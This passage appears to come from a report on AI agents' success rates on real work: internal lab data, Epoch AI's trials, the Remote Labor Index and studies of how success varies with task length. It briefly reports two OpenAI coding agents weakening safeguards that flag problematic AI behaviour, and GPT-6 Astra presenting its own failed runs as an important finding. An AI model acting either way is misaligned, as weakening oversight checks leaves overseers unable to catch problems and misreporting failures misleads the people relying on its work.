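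The bias can also lower the success rate, because researchers may trust agents with harder problems as the agents improve. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Some of the improvement is probably real, since agents also improved on the fixed set of freelance projects described below, but the OpenAI figures can't show how much.

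According to the Rundown AI, the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", work that looks plausible but is poor. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

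Two other episodes from October show why someone still has to check finished work. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent could do this and still complete its task, so a success rate might not reflect it. OpenAI also released a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

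### Code that people still steer

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code in October 2026, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Agents therefore completed only about 12% of changes from start to finish. The share of code written by AI, which companies often quote, is a poor measure of end-to-end success.

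The 88% isn't a failure rate either, because a programmer may correct an agent that would have fixed the problem itself a few minutes later, or may write part of a change out of habit. The figure depends on a firm's rules and its staff's caution as well as the agent's ability.

Anthropic, using a third measure, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to the Rundown AI, leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure gives more weight to tasks that would take people longer and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A task that Claude led could still count as a failure by OpenAI's standard if a person had to step in, so readers can't use these percentages to rank the three companies.

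### Epoch AI's own jobs

Early in 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested whether agents could do several of his own work tasks to the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, and they failed all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an article by Claude Opus 4.5 that looked acceptable at first, but had enough problems with style and accuracy that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. Ho estimated a 5% chance that an agent would succeed at this task by the end of 2026, even with two rounds of comments from staff.

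A larger test followed in October, with six models attempting 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements on Epoch's marking scheme. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say they would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

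An agent can score 65% and finish no tasks because the chances of meeting each requirement multiply, as they do for the steps in a long task. With ten independent requirements, a 65% chance of meeting each one gives about a 1% chance of meeting them all, and a 95% chance gives 60%. An agent's average score can therefore rise a long way before it finishes any tasks, after which the number of finished tasks climbs quickly.

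Some of the mistakes would have caused serious problems if nobody had noticed them. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

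In November Epoch tried again with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two named in the title, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

These results are weaker evidence of failure than they look. Eleven failures in 11 tasks are compatible with a true success rate as high as 24%. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and the company now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents master, agents will always look unready to replace its staff on the tasks that remain.

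### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 completed projects from the open market, most of them bought from freelancers, along with the original instructions and files. The projects include architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

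Each agent receives the same instructions and files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

| When published | Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent tested | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

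The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The models in that test also had better surrounding software, so the models themselves don't account for all of the rise. Anthropic published the November figure in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

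Success on these projects grew faster than METR's time horizons would imply. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the success curve is as steep as GPT-5's, an agent that starts at 2.5% success should reach about 15% after a year. Gains on benchmarks carry over to paid work, although they arrived late.

If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours on METR's tasks, the curve fitted to those tasks predicts a 73% success rate on an 11.5-hour project, compared with about 21% on the index. Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks are mostly software, while many of the freelance projects require visual judgment. The standard on the index is also higher, since matching a specialist's finished product is harder than passing a set of tests.

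Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with people, which agents might find harder than the rest, and back-end programming, which is probably one of agents' strengths, so the exclusions could bias the result in either direction. They report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the work is bad. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of it at random would agree 95% of the time. Agreement matters much more at an acceptance rate of 41%, where many decisions are presumably close.

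Even a 41% success rate may not save a client much money. On a $200 project, the agent avoids an average of $83 in freelancer fees per attempt, because the client still has to pay a freelancer after each failure. The client saves money only if running the agent and checking its work together cost less than $83.

### Are benchmark horizons dozens of times too long?

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the data from OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts based on METR's horizons. Naam extrapolated from recent models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the 80% horizons that METR's method would give them. The table compares 80% horizons on the companies' internal work with these estimates and with those in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid AI progress.

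| Source of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Extrapolation for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by these multiples gives an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. A logistic curve through the two October success rates in the first table of this section (46% at about three hours and 35% at about six) gives a similar 80% horizon of 16 minutes, and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours.

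Naam's post takes up three objections, and the choice of what to delegate raises a fourth.

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't measure task length, so converting its scores to hours makes the size of the gap less certain but doesn't remove it. The estimate for the same models is about six and a half hours, close to the four to seven hours estimated earlier from METR's recent 50% horizon. Even four hours is 20 times OpenAI's internal horizon. The multiples of 133 and 177 are less informative because they compare the best models available with the ones the companies' staff were actually using.

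**Differences between companies.** Public tests don't show Anthropic's agents far enough ahead of the others to explain a 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's recent rate. Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on Epoch's index in October. Anthropic may still be far ahead. Naam complains that the company hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from the assessment mentioned earlier, which found the company's models improving about twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads that assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

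**Impossible tasks.** METR mostly uses tasks that at least one person has completed, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist or pursue an idea that can't work. If 15% of the delegated tasks were impossible, the same calculation from OpenAI's two success rates would give an 80% horizon of 34 minutes on the possible ones, instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be nearly 80 minutes. Impossible tasks at these rates would make the internal 80% horizon too low by a factor of two to five, but not by a factor of 33.

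If researchers do the quick, easy jobs themselves or give them to ordinary software, the tasks left for agents will be unusually hard. The estimated times may also be for people who already know the project, while METR times outsiders. If OpenAI's staff work three times as fast as an outsider would, a task that takes them 12 minutes would count as 36 minutes on METR's scale.

Combining this last guess with the allowance for impossible tasks would shrink the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sixfold. Neither guess rests on published data, so the true gap could easily be larger. Naam's comparison is more convincing as a warning to users not to apply a benchmark horizon to their own work. The gap can't be used to measure how much METR has overestimated what agents can do.

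Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. Such estimates depend heavily on how the curve is fitted. If March and October each get a separate curve, OpenAI's success rates imply that the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. If the two curves share a slope, the assumption under which METR's own curves predicted best, the horizon quadrupled in those seven months. It then doubled every three and a half months, almost exactly METR's recent rate. Neither calculation corrects for changes in what researchers delegated.

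### Does success fall with length in ordinary jobs?

Most of the evidence that success falls steeply as tasks get longer comes from software and research. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of work and found only a gentle decline. They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, had 41 language models respond to realistic examples, and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the job. A response succeeded if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

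The title contrasts two patterns of automation. If success falls steeply with length, each new model suddenly becomes able to do a band of tasks that earlier ones nearly always failed, like a wave breaking. If the curve is flat, success rises a little at every length, like a tide. The researchers' formula is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes of human time)

At the average success rate of 60%, making a task ten times as long lowers success by only about 6.6 percentage points. The table compares this with GPT-5's curve on METR's tasks.

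| Human time | Ordinary text-based tasks (41 models) | METR's tasks (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 73% | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 68% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 66% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 23% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 4% |

The decline also varied between fields. In about half of them, success fell by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points when tasks were ten times longer, and in the rest the researchers found no clear relationship. Average success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair (where the study covered only tasks with a written component), so a task's field was at least as informative about success as its length.

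Several features of the study probably flatten the curve. The researchers kept only tasks for which GPT-4 predicted that a language model would save at least 10% of the time, which excluded many tasks that models can't do. The models wrote responses, whereas METR's agents had to take a long series of actions, each of which could go wrong. The raters estimated how long tasks take, and random errors in those estimates weaken the measured relationship between length and success. Raters may also miss more mistakes in a long document than in a short one, which would make the models look more successful on longer tasks than they were. The curve was slightly flatter when Mertens and colleagues controlled for the model, the occupation and the rater, so mixing strong and weak models doesn't explain the flatness.

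A flat curve also makes time horizons misleading. Taken literally, the formula gives a 50% horizon of 100 hours and an 80% horizon of less than three seconds. On 90-minute tasks, frontier models improved from about 60% success in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Because the curve is flat, this gain corresponds to a horizon that doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's, even though the failure rate halves only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% by 2030 if the trend continues, and treat this as a fast scenario.

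*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* is evidence against the idea that the time a task takes a human predicts AI success across all kinds of work, but not against the steep fall in success on long tasks made up of many dependent steps. In OpenAI's internal figures, which come from real work, doubling the length of a task cut the odds of success by half in March and by 37% in October. GPT-5's odds fell by 43% with each doubling on METR's tasks, but by only 8% in the ordinary text-based jobs.

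The flatter curve is a problem for someone who needs reliable work, because shortening the tasks helps less. A programmer can raise an agent's success rate a great deal by giving it shorter tasks, but in the jobs that Mertens and colleagues studied, about a quarter of the models' responses to one-minute tasks were still not good enough to use.
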